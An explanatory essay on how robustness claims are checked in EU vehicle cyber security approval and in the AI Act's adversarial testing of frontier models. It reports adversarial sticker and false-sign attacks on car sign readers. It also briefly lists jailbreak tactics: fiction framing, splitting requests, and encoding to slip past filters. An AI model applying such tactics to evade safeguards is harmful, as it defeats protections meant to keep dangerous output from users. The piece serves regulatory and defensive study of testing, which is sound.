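# Robustness claims in vehicle approval and the mandated adversarial testing of frontier AI

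## Robustness claims and the ways to check them

In engineering, robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions turn unfavourable. In computer security, those conditions include a person deliberately trying to make the system fail. Such attacks can target cars that use software to read road signs, steer and brake, as well as the large AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants. European law now covers both. Vehicle makers must satisfy a public authority, before sale, that they have protected their vehicles against attack. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable AI models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. In both cases the maker ends up making a robustness claim, a statement that a system keeps behaving acceptably against an attacker with specified access, effort and aims. The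 value of such a claim depends on how it was checked.

### Adversarial inputs

Many attacks on AI systems work through the ordinary input and require no break-in. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary designs to make a machine-learning system produce wrong outputs.

In a well-known vehicle case published in 2020, researchers at the security firm McAfee first built their own sign classifier around a webcam. It read a 35 mph speed-limit sign correctly when they covered part of the sign or placed stickers on it at random, but misread it when they chose the stickers to cause an error. They then tried the chosen stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which used Mobileye's closed commercial cameras. The attack worked almost at once, and kept working as they removed stickers, even when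 only a strip of black tape about two inches long remained, extending the middle bar of the 3. The car displayed a limit of 85 mph, and with one version of its cruise control engaged it began to accelerate towards that speed before the driver braked. The tape had no apparent effect on a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, though McAfee described its testing of that car as very limited. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* noted that Tesla had by then moved to other cameras. The problem has outlasted that hardware. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 97% success rate in making the sign readers of two production brands detect signs that were not there.

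The equivalent for a language model is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. A safeguard may be training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, or a separate filter on its inputs and outputs. Someone whose plain question is refused can present the same request as a scene in a novel, split it into a series of harmless-looking questions, or write it in a code that the model can interpret but the filter cannot.

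The two cases differ in what the attacker may change. Research on images usually limits the attacker to small alterations. It fixes a measure of distance D and a budget ε, and counts an altered version x′ of an input x as adversarial if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the system gets x′ wrong. Jailbreaks fit that definition badly. They are closer to malicious software that must get past a detector, another case that Carlini and colleagues discuss. A malware writer can rewrite the program freely as long as it still does its damage, and someone writing a jailbreak can reword a request completely as long as the answer still contains what the safeguards should have withheld.

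### Average case and worst case

Vehicle regulation developed around a different kind of property, such as braking distance. In *Cyber Security regulation*, Flix, Luján and Elpuente (2022) describe the classic approval test from inside IDIADA, a Spanish company that carries out such tests. The rule prescribes a procedure under controlled conditions, so that the result is repeatable, and a value that the vehicle must reach. Carrying out the test then takes only equipment and trained staff. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that conventional vehicle rules like these test few conditions and set pass criteria only for those conditions.

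This is reasonable for brakes. A car that stops well on the test track will stop about as well on similar roads, and the weather varies without regard to how the brakes work. An attacker, however, studies the design and looks for the conditions in which it fails. Flix and colleagues therefore ask their own field how anyone could define a specific cyber security test when new threats and vulnerabilities come to light every day. A fixed test has a weakness even without an attacker. Fernández Llorca and colleagues observe that a maker could tune a driver-assistance system to the standard dummy on the track and leave it poor at reacting to pedestrians in other clothes.

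Fernández Llorca and colleagues separate benign accuracy, which a system shows when no attacker is present, from adversarial accuracy, which it shows under attack. To measure benign accuracy, a tester draws a few hundred or a few thousand typical inputs and computes the mean error. Measuring adversarial accuracy requires a search. Let f be the model, y the right answer and L a score for how wrong the output is. In one common formulation, the tester finds, for every input x, the permitted variant x′ that makes L(f(x′), y) as large as possible, and then averages those maxima. Another formulation averages the smallest change to each input that causes an error. McAfee used an informal version of this last measure when it removed one sticker after another.

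Random testing is a poor substitute for searching for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing any failure. By the same arithmetic, a tester would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance, while an attacker who knows where to look may need only one. Testers usually cannot compute the true worst case because there are far too many variants to try, so they estimate it with the best attack they have. A weak attack therefore makes a system look more robust than it is.

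Adversarial testing of vehicles is useful even if few people have a reason to attack them. If a capable adversary tries hard and fails to make a system misbehave, that is also good evidence that it will not misbehave by chance. It is still fair to object that a worst case matters only if somebody has a reason to find it. Carlini and colleagues concede that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, and McAfee called its own result "highly academic". The objection has less force for language models, where the person who writes the input is often the person who wants the forbidden answer.

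### What a claim has to name

Calling a system "robust" means almost nothing without a threat model, the security researchers' term for assumptions about an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The two manufacturer claims that follow are invented.

| Vague claim | Complete claim |
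|---|---|
| The camera system is robust against manipulated traffic signs. | In daylight, an attacker who may put stickers on a speed-limit sign but may not touch the car, who owns a camera of the same model but cannot see its software, and who has four weeks to experiment, cannot make the camera report a limit more than 10 mph above the true one. |

A critic could "refute" the vague claim by sawing down the sign, and its author could dismiss any embarrassing result as outside the claim's scope. The complete claim prevents both by specifying the attacker, the access, the effort and the failure that counts. An 85 mph reading of a 35 mph sign would refute it. A 45 mph reading, which McAfee also obtained on its laboratory classifier, would not, but a reader who thinks that 45 in a 35 zone is dangerous enough can now say exactly where the claim is too modest. A successful attack at night would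 be worth knowing about but would not refute the claim, which covers only daylight.

Published attack figures need the same details. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing success rates across threat models or attackers' objectives. Even a single set of experiments can produce very different headline figures. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from commercial cars. They achieved 100% success against certain functions, but saw no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car.

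With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set by training). With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, perhaps with a limit on the number of tries. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a grey-box level between these two and a "no-box" level at which the attacker cannot query the system at all. Researchers prefer white-box attacks for measuring a defence because they are generally the strongest. A system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

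Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that an audit needs white-box access, through an independent third party bound to confidentiality. A manufacturer may object that a black-box test is more realistic because outsiders never see its software. They accept that this is true of cars, short of a leak, but base their conclusion on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the defender assumes that the enemy knows how the system works and keeps secret only something easy to replace, such as a key. McAfee's result shows why secrecy of design is a weak defence, since the researchers developed their stickers on their own classifier and then used them successfully against a camera they could not inspect. The manufacturer's objection does not apply to AI models whose developers publish the weights. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers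 then have full white-box access and that the developer can no longer repair the copies already released.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose a car maker answers the tape attack with a cross-check. The car compares the speed limit its camera reads with the limit stored in its map, and ignores the camera when the two differ by more than 20 mph. An inspector can check whether this works in four ways, each stronger than the last.

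The inspector can find gaps and contradictions by reading the maker's risk assessment, the design of the cross-check and the reported test results. For instance, the risk assessment may never consider altered signs. But the inspector cannot tell from these documents whether the engineers left the cross-check out of the production software.

The inspector can confirm that the documented measure, a cross-check of signs against the map, is present. He puts up an 85 mph sign on a road that the map lists at 35 and drives a car of the type past it. If the car ignores the sign, the cross-check exists and works on the case it was built for.

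A more demanding inspector repeats the maker's test. If the maker reports results for forty altered signs, the inspector runs the same forty and compares the results. This guards against careless or dishonest reporting. Flix and colleagues describe a similar check in vehicle approval, where the testing organisation can witness or perform some of the proposed tests and judge whether the measures suffice for a given risk. But the maker chose the forty signs, and quite possibly left the choice to the engineers who designed the cross-check. Carlini and colleagues regard this as the constant danger in robustness research. Designers who have worked on a defence for a long time easily come to believe in it, especially once the usual attacks have failed. Those attacks fail partly because other people tuned them against other defences.

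Finally, the inspector can try to defeat the measure. An inspector who knows about the cross-check can look for roads where the map lists no limit, feed the car a false position so that it looks up the wrong street, or alter the sign to read 50 instead of 85, which keeps the discrepancy at 15 mph and under the threshold. The forty signs may include none of these attacks. Security researchers call someone who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it an adaptive attacker, and they call a group that plays this role for the defender a red team.

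The difference in strength has mattered in practice. Some defences of image classifiers made standard attacks fail by disrupting the gradients, which attackers use to work out how to alter an image. Attackers who understood this recovered the same information by querying the model or by optimising a different quantity, and showed that the classifiers were still vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that other researchers soon refuted most papers that proposed a defence, and Sinha and colleagues still saw little progress on image classifiers in 2025.

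For regulatory purposes, a robustness claim is exercised when someone with the means and incentive to break it has tried to do so and recorded the attempt. Otherwise it is unexercised. Reading documents or checking that a safeguard is present does not exercise a claim, however diligently an inspector does it. Repeating the maker's test does not exercise it either. If that test was a serious attack, the maker's attackers had already exercised the claim, and the inspector only confirms their record. The distinction concerns the evidence a regulator holds, so an unexercised claim may well be true and an exercised one may have failed.

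### Who checks, and what the law asks of them

In the European Union, vehicles are checked through type approval, which *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, or a system or part of one, meets the relevant requirements. One approval covers every vehicle built to the approved design. The approval authority is a national body that can designate a technical service, such as a testing laboratory, to carry out tests and inspections.

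The United States has no such step. NHTSA, the country's road safety regulator, issues no type approvals. Its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) explains that manufacturers certify their own compliance, which in the agency's view saves the cost and delay of testing by government mandate. American makers can market a vehicle without approval from any authority, as ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* notes. No authority therefore has to accept the maker's evidence before the first sale, although NHTSA has run a compliance testing programme since 1968.

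The AI Act sorts models by capability. A general-purpose model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Such a model is classed as "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which are to be evaluated with technical tools and methodologies, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The 2024 text of Article 51(2) presumes a model has those capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of models in this class must carry out adversarial testing.

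UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the vehicle cyber security rule of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, requires the approval authority or its technical service to test a vehicle of the type, by sampling. This test verifies that the maker has implemented the measures it documented, while the maker is responsible for testing whether those measures are effective. Critics who sometimes suggest that the authorities only read paperwork are therefore wrong, but they could accurately object that the authority's test does not have to check effectiveness. The AI Act seems stronger because it explicitly mentions adversarial testing. Yet a developer can meet a duty to test and document either by making a determined attempt to break its model or by producing extensive paperwork, and it is still unclear which the Act will lead developers to do.

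## How vehicle approval checks resistance to attack

To sell its car in the European Union, the maker whose car cross-checks speed-limit signs against its map needs an approval under UN Regulation No. 155, UNECE's rule on vehicle cyber security. An approval authority assesses the company first, then the car. The rule covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and lighter vehicles such as motorcycles, provided they contain at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs a function such as the brakes or the locks. It has applied to new types of car in the EU since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, an overview by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority.

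### A certificate for the company

The manufacturer first applies for a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), the documented processes by which it finds, treats and monitors the risk of attack. The documents specify who looks for threats, how engineers rate them, how the company tests a vehicle, and what it does when someone reports a weakness in vehicles already on the road. They must cover development, production and the period after production, until no vehicle of the type is still in use. They must also show how the company manages risks from its suppliers.

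The company submits these documents with a signed declaration and must demonstrate to the authority that the processes exist. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority may check at any time during that period whether the company still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if it does not.

Italy's transport ministry published its audit procedure in *Methods and criteria* (2022). A commission of two or three people spends up to six days reading the documents, five preparing the audit and five at the company. It then gives every item on a checklist 2, 1 or 0 points. A company fails if any item scores 0. The monitoring item, for example, rules out a company that has no source of information about new threats or no staff to watch for them. If no item scores 0, the company passes with an average of at least 1.7. With an average between 1.4 and 1.7, it must make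 corrections and undergo another audit. The ministry also returns for a surveillance audit at least once every twelve months.

Of the four kinds of check, this is the reading of documents, with interviews added. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls the regulation "audit based". Such an audit can show that a company has a process for testing its cars, but not that any car withstands an attack. The audit is still useful, because when a new attack appears after approval, a company that monitors its fleet and can repair a weakness quickly is better placed than one that merely passed a good test several years ago. An assessor can tell the two apart only by examining the company.

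### The risk assessment and its list of threats

After obtaining the certificate, the maker applies for approval of the vehicle type. The most important document in this application is the risk assessment, which Regulation No. 155 requires to be "exhaustive". It must cover the parts of the vehicle, how they interact and their connections with outside systems. It must also cover every threat in part A of the regulation's Annex 5, "as well as any other relevant risk".

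The maker must then protect the vehicle against the risks it has identified. Parts B and C of the annex list countermeasures for the threats, and the maker must adopt the relevant ones, or find another measure where the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. The protection need only be "proportionate". Under the Italian criteria, a maker may rate a threat from the annex as "not relevant" or its risk as "negligible", and may argue that a negligible risk needs no countermeasure. Much of the rest of the process therefore depends on the maker's ratings.

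Part A sorts threats into seven groups: back-end servers, communication channels, software updates, human mistakes, external connections, data and code, and weaknesses left over from design. Most entries describe intrusions, such as a dishonest employee abusing access to a server, a thief extracting cryptographic keys, someone plugging an infected USB stick into the dashboard, or an attacker flooding the car's internal network with messages until it stops working. Four parts of the list come closest to describing adversarial inputs to a camera, which need no intrusion.

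| Annex 5 entry | Threat | Assigned countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Forged messages, including forged satellite-positioning messages | The vehicle verifies that messages are authentic and intact |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| 20.3 and 20.4 | Evasion of monitoring systems; falsified driving data such as mileage or speed | Access control; comparing data from different sources could also help |
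| 32.1 | Added or exchanged hardware, including sensors; manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |

The entry on forged messages covers one of the attacks on the cross-check, the false position that makes the car look up the wrong street. But no entry covers the strip of tape on the sign, false lane markings, or images projected onto the road.

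The omission looks odd beside the last entry in the table. Its example of manipulated sensor information is a magnet placed near a gearbox's Hall effect sensor, which responds to magnetic fields. The magnet gives a working sensor false input about the physical world without any software being breached, just as the tape does to the camera. UNECE's list thus covers the principle behind adversarial perception, but only for tampering with the car itself, and the tape is placed on a road sign.

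With one exception, the assigned countermeasures do not suit an attack with tape either. A car cannot verify a road sign's authenticity the way it verifies a digitally signed message, and measures against unauthorised access do not help when nobody touches the car. The exception is comparing data from different sources, which the cross-check does. The annex suggests this as a remedy for falsified data, in a group of threats about manipulating what the vehicle stores or transmits.

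The regulation seems to require the maker to consider altered signs, because the camera is an electronic component, the annex includes the magnet, and the maker has to assess any other relevant risk. The maker could argue that a sticker is not a cyber threat, since the regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". If a maker ignores a threat that the annex lists, the regulation names that failure as a ground for refusal. Altered signs are not on the list, so the authority has to think of the problem and raise it, and someone must first establish that the threat is relevant.

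Industry standards do not settle the matter. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, ISO/SAE 21434, the main standard for cyber security engineering in road vehicles, maps closely on to Regulation No. 155. The Italian criteria accept its work products as evidence for nearly every requirement. The standard sets out a method for analysing threats and rating risks, but the analyst has to come up with the threats. ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when nothing is broken but the system is not good enough, as when low sun blinds a camera. The altered sign is a similar problem, but the standard excludes cyber security threats and deliberate abuse. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, extends safety engineering to AI components such as a sign classifier. Regulation No. 155 calls for approval authorities to employ people with knowledge of automotive risk assessment. It gives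 three standards as examples, including ISO/SAE 21434 and the forerunner of ISO 21448, but not ISO/PAS 8800, which did not exist when the regulation was drafted.

Engineers following these standards can overlook the tape. A safety engineer may leave it to the security team because it is placed deliberately, and a security engineer looking for ways into the vehicle may never think of it because it needs no access to the car's electronics.

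### What the authority reads

The maker submits a formal package of documents to the authority or its technical service with the application. The maker may keep further material but must open it for inspection. If some of it contains trade secrets, the maker must still disclose enough for a proper check, and the authority keeps that information confidential. The authority must refuse approval if it has not received enough information to assess the vehicle.

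Paragraph 5.1.1 of the regulation then requires the authority to verify "by means of document checks" the maker's information about suppliers, the risk assessment, the test results, the design of the security measures, the ability to detect and respond to attacks, and the logging of data for later investigation. For the car with the cross-check, an inspector at this stage reads that the maker identified a risk of false speed readings and designed the cross-check in response, and that its tests went well.

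Those tests matter because they are the only ones required to measure effectiveness. Under paragraph 7.3.6, the maker must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing to verify the effectiveness of the security measures" before approval. The paragraph does not specify an attacker, a level of access or an amount of effort, so the maker chooses the threat model. One maker could give an outside red team the design of the cross-check and six weeks to defeat it. Another could have the engineers who wrote the cross-check test it on forty altered signs. Both would have a test report and could call their testing sufficient.

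An attentive inspector could treat the two reports differently. The Italian criteria, which follow a UN interpretation document, list information that a maker could provide: what it tested and why, the method and effort involved, the testers and their qualifications, and the criteria for passing. These are most of the details that separate a complete robustness claim from a vague one. An authority that insisted on them could recognise the forty signs as a weak test and refuse approval for insufficient testing. However, the list is only illustrative, and its last item is "confirmation" of a "successful outcome", which encourages the maker to present the attacks that failed. A red team's report is often most informative about the attacks that worked before the engineers repaired the measure.

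If the maker used a capable red team and recorded the team's attempt, its robustness claim has been tested and the authority has the evidence. Regulation No. 155 allows this and arguably encourages it, but does not guarantee it.

### What the authority tests

Besides reviewing documents, the authority or its technical service must test a vehicle of the type to verify that the maker "has implemented the cyber security measures they have documented" (paragraph 5.1.2). The testers may work alone or with the maker. They test a sample of the measures, focusing on, but not limited to, risks that the risk assessment rates as high.

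Read literally, the paragraph requires the inspector to check that the measures are present. For the cross-check, one drive past the 85 mph sign would be enough. He would learn something about effectiveness by testing the sign altered to read 50, but the paragraph doesn't require that test, though nothing in the regulation forbids it.

Italian practice goes further than this minimum. The technical service studies the risk analysis and the maker's test results, then repeats some of the physical tests "in order to check the effectiveness" of the maker's countermeasures. It supervises these tests at the maker's site or in an accredited laboratory, normally with help from outside experts. The car must pass them and average at least 1.7 on the checklist, with no zeros. This is similar to what Flix and colleagues describe for Spain. Because the technical service only repeats the maker's tests,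 it will not try a sign that stays under the threshold unless the maker did.

The timetable also limits what the Italian testers can attempt. They have at most two days to prepare the assessment, three to carry it out on site and two to repeat tests. The ministry allows at most 17 days for the whole procedure, from the first look at the certificate to the issue of the approval. Two days are enough to rerun selected tests with the maker's equipment at hand, but leave little time to study an unfamiliar design, develop an attack and try another if it fails.

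The required qualifications are also suited to assessing a case that somebody else has built. The cyber security expert on the Italian team needs a master's degree in engineering or architecture with a professional licence, five years in a technical service, thorough knowledge of Regulation No. 155 and the related standards, and a course of at least 40 hours. The requirements do not include experience of attacking systems. The outside experts may well have it, and the ministry's arrangements allow a good one to suggest a test that the maker overlooked.

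Less information is public for the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In the Netherlands, a technical service needs a designation from the approval authority, RDW, before it may carry out tests under Regulation No. 155. RDW introduced rules for these designations in May 2025, but they refer applicants to an information package and do not describe the tests (RDW, 2025). In the United Kingdom, the Vehicle Certification Agency's overview mentions audits, submitted management systems and interviews, but no tests on vehicles. Paragraph 5.1.2 binds the agency like any other approval authority, so this omission does not mean that it performs none. It does suggest that the agency regards the review of management systems as the characteristic part of the procedure.

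### What a sample can miss

Sampling is a sensible economy when a vehicle has many security measures, but it has a cost that is easy to calculate. Suppose that a maker lists 100 measures, that 5 of them are ineffective, and that the technical service tests 10 chosen at random. Suppose also that every test is perfect, so that an ineffective measure always fails if the service tests it. The service will overlook all 5 if each of them happens to be among the 90 measures it does not test. The chance is 90 in 100 for one of them, then 89 in 99 for the next, and so on:

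P(all 5 missed) = (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

In about 58% of such approvals, the authority would find nothing wrong. Doubling the sample from 10 to 20 measures would reduce that figure to about 32%. The service would have to test 45 measures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five ineffective ones, and finding one would not reveal the other four.

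Regulation No. 155 does not require a random sample, and a sample directed at high risks can be much more likely to find an ineffective measure. Suppose the maker rates 20 of the 100 measures as guarding against high risks, and 3 of the 5 ineffective ones are in that group. If the service draws all 10 tests from the group, its chance of missing every ineffective measure falls to about 11%. But this depends on the maker's ratings. If the maker underestimated the risks that all five ineffective measures address, those measures lie outside the group and the same sample is certain to miss them. An error in the risk assessment then weakens both the protection the maker designs and the authority's choice of what to test. The words "focused but not limited to" allow a technical service to guard against this by drawing some tests from the risks rated low.

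Even a 42% chance of detection may influence a maker who does not know which measures the service will test, because a failed test can delay the sale of a whole model. Tax authorities rely on the same effect when they audit a fraction of returns. This deterrent works best against carelessness and dishonesty, since a maker who sincerely believes in a weak measure does not expect it to fail.

The assumption of perfect tests is very generous. Perfect tests would reveal whether a measure is effective, but paragraph 5.1.2 requires only tests that reveal whether it is present. If the maker built all 100 measures as documented, the technical service could check every one for presence and still miss the five ineffective ones. A larger sample also does not help with a measure that the maker should have taken but never listed. If the risk assessment omitted altered signs, for example, the countermeasure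 for them would not be on the list that the inspector samples.

### Refusal, peer review and the yearly report

The authority must refuse approval if the maker has not met a requirement for the vehicle type. Paragraph 5.1.3 gives four examples: the maker did not perform the exhaustive risk assessment, did not protect the vehicle against the risks it identified, did not secure the parts of the vehicle that run software added after sale, or did not sufficiently test whether its measures work before approval.

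An authority that discovered how to defeat the cross-check could rely on this paragraph. If the maker identified false speed readings as a risk, a successful attack is strong evidence that it did not protect the vehicle against them. The law therefore does not prevent authorities from attacking vehicles and acting on the results, but it does not require them to, and those that don't have fewer disputes with manufacturers.

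That difference matters beyond national borders, because countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals. Germany does not re-examine a car approved under Italian criteria. Regulation No. 155 therefore includes an unusual system of peer review. At least 14 days before granting its first approval, an authority must inform the others of its methods and criteria through DETA, a secure database run by UNECE. It must give enough detail for them to understand the minimum performance it demands and how it verifies this. The others have 14 days to comment. If they disagree with the authority and fail to resolve the matter, a UNECE working party must settle on a common interpretation, which binds them all. The authority also uploads each approval to the database, with its supporting documents, within 14 days.

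This should make it harder for a manufacturer to seek out the most lenient authority. In Italy, applicants also declare on a form that they have made no similar application elsewhere and that no other authority has refused the type. But the authorities compare methods and paperwork, and a shared method that consists of repeating the maker's tests will miss whatever those tests miss in every country that adopts it. Outsiders have no access to the secure database and depend on authorities that choose to publish, such as Italy's.

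After approval, the maker must report the results of its monitoring at least once a year, including relevant information on new attacks, and confirm that the countermeasures in its vehicles "are still effective". The authority verifies this information and can require a remedy. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the CSMS certificate, and the maker can then lose the approvals that depend on it. The maker must also notify the authority of any change to the vehicle that affects its cyber security, and the authority decides whether new tests are needed.

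The yearly report is the only part of the procedure that draws on real attacks. When criminals try to steal a car model electronically and the maker records what they did, their attempts test its security in a way that no approval test does. Researchers who break into production cars supply similar evidence. But the report comes through the maker and can include only attacks that somebody noticed. If a car misreads a doctored speed-limit sign, its logs may show only an unremarkable reading of 85 mph. When a report lists no successful attacks, the authority cannot easily tell whether the car resisted them, nobody tried, or nobody noticed.

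### Automated driving

A driver who sees the car accelerate towards 85 mph can brake, as the McAfee testers did. This safeguard is missing when the system drives by itself, and such systems have separate approval rules. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and brakes within its lane until it asks the driver to take over. It requires track tests, for example with another car that cuts in or an obstacle that blocks the lane. For attacks, it relies on Regulation No. 155, and compliance with that regulation counts as demonstrating that the security measures are effective. Such compliance is limited evidence of effectiveness, because the test that Regulation No. 155 requires the authority to carry out checks whether the measures are present.

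The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. Its drafters considered such systems too complex for performance requirements and tests alone, so they also required the maker to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The authority must also run its own tests. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, JRC (2025), gives guidance on these tests in a report that also explains how to interpret the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. An amendment in March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), aligned the EU rules with the framework then emerging at the United Nations and allowed approval of automated valet parking in unlimited numbers.

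That framework includes UN Regulation No. 185, which UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described the new rules as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The text is still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the contracting parties on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

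Regulation No. 185 moves further away from the classic vehicle test. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that it relies more on the maker's safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report that appears with UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A parallel set of global rules, also intended for countries without type approval, shows what this involves. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the maker must have its management system audited, show that its simulations and road tests are credible, submit the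 safety case, and report serious occurrences once the vehicles are in use.

A safety case is useful because no list of track tests could represent everything that a driverless car meets in a city. The maker must explain why the car is safe in general and give evidence for each step of the explanation. Critics of the method doubt that a regulator can detect a safety case that is persuasive but mistaken.

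The authority will still test the vehicle. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes "confirmatory testing" in an assessment, and two proposals from April 2026 for the wording of that guidance differ somewhat on what the tests should confirm. SAE, an engineering body that publishes technical standards, wanted them to verify that the maker's own testing was accurate, except for road tests that nobody can replicate precisely. SAE's *ADS* (2026) would also let the assessor ask for more scenarios or variations, but the maker would supply the extra evidence under a protocol both sides had agreed on. This too would largely repeat the maker's own tests.

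The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) leaves assessors more freedom. When choosing scenarios, they may consider how the system works and the claims in the safety case, and they may test inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or beyond it, on a track or in simulation. An assessor who looks for the conditions most likely to refute a claim in the safety case works much like an adaptive attacker. In simulation, the assessor could also try thousands of variants of a scene, which is impossible in two days at a test site. But the summaries of both proposals refer only to scenarios and operating conditions, and don't mention anyone trying to fool the car. A test just outside the permitted weather conditions shows how the system behaves when it reaches its limits by chance. To test resistance to the tape, the assessor would have to change the scene in whatever way the classifier handles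 worst.

The UK's *ADS* (2025), submitted in October 2025 during the drafting, contained draft provisions on cyber security and software updates. In any case, Regulation No. 155 applies to a driverless car as it does to any other car with an electronic control unit, with the same list of threats and the same sampled test of documented measures.

Much will depend on the authorities that use the new rule first. When Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's competence would also apply to countries that merely accept approvals from elsewhere, the United Kingdom's representative explained that they would apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to the session reports accompanying UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The guidance will probably arrive late. The timetable accompanying UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on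 Global Technical Regulation* (2026) sets a discussion for November 2026 and possible adoption for March 2027. The regulation is due to take effect more than a month before that adoption date, so an authority that receives an application in February will have to decide for itself how hard to test.

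## What outside tests of approved vehicles found

Approval authorities do not have to attack the vehicles they approve, so most public evidence about how production cars respond to attacks on their cameras comes from university researchers who test borrowed or rented cars. They have fooled some production systems with cheap printed material, but have also found that many attacks from the research literature have no effect on real cars. The largest study tested the kind of system that European authorities approve, but in cars on sale in the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Its results therefore do not show directly what any particular approval missed.

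### Hidden signs and false signs

The early demonstrations each tested one or two systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The same year, Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that small stickers on the road could lead a Tesla on Autopilot towards the oncoming lane. *PaniCar* (2025), a later study of driver-assistance cameras, cites this work alongside McAfee's tape. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630 unit treated images shown for a few milliseconds as real objects. These demonstrations showed that such attacks could work on a commercial product, but not how often they would.

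To measure that, Wang and colleagues took three published methods for hiding a sign from a camera, each of which had also worked on research models other than the one it was developed on. They used each method with two publicly available sign detectors to produce six printed attacks on a stop sign and six on a 25 mph sign. The four cars were 2023 and 2024 models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. On sunny afternoons, the team drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park, starting about 50 metres away, and ran every combination three times. The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

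| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Car stores signs it has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful attacks worked in all three runs. Of all the combinations, 6.67% succeeded, whereas the three methods' inventors had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar research models. The earlier figures were also a poor guide to which attack a car maker should worry about. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, reliably hid the stop sign from Car 2 when the team used one of the two detectors to produce the attack.

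Each test had only three runs. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three about one time in twenty, so a single zero in the table rules out only a very reliable attack. Wang and colleagues respond that the camera has many chances to read a sign on each approach, and that thirty runs per test would take more than ten hours for each car, during which the light would change completely. The 84 failed runs together make it very unlikely that these attacks work on most cars most of the time. The team's estimate that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023 is harder to accept. It counts all sales of five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

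Newer work tested production cars with false signs. Ma and colleagues, who reported the 97% success rate on two production brands mentioned earlier, used a text-to-image model to make pictures that look like graffiti or advertising but that a sign-recognition system classifies as a traffic sign. They drove past each picture ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either ahead of the car or to the side, while an observer in the back seat watched the dashboard. One car displayed a 5 km/h limit and another displayed a warning of children crossing.

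A false sign appearing on the dashboard does not show that an accident would follow. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in simulation, where their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Older attacks never made it stop, because the simulated car recognised them too late. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the picture showed a real sign, but only 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life, so people might still notice it. The attack worked less often in the dark against some systems. Against a research detector, the false stop sign worked in 85.4% of cases on a sunny day and 47.8% at night, although the false speed limit stayed above 96% in all lighting.

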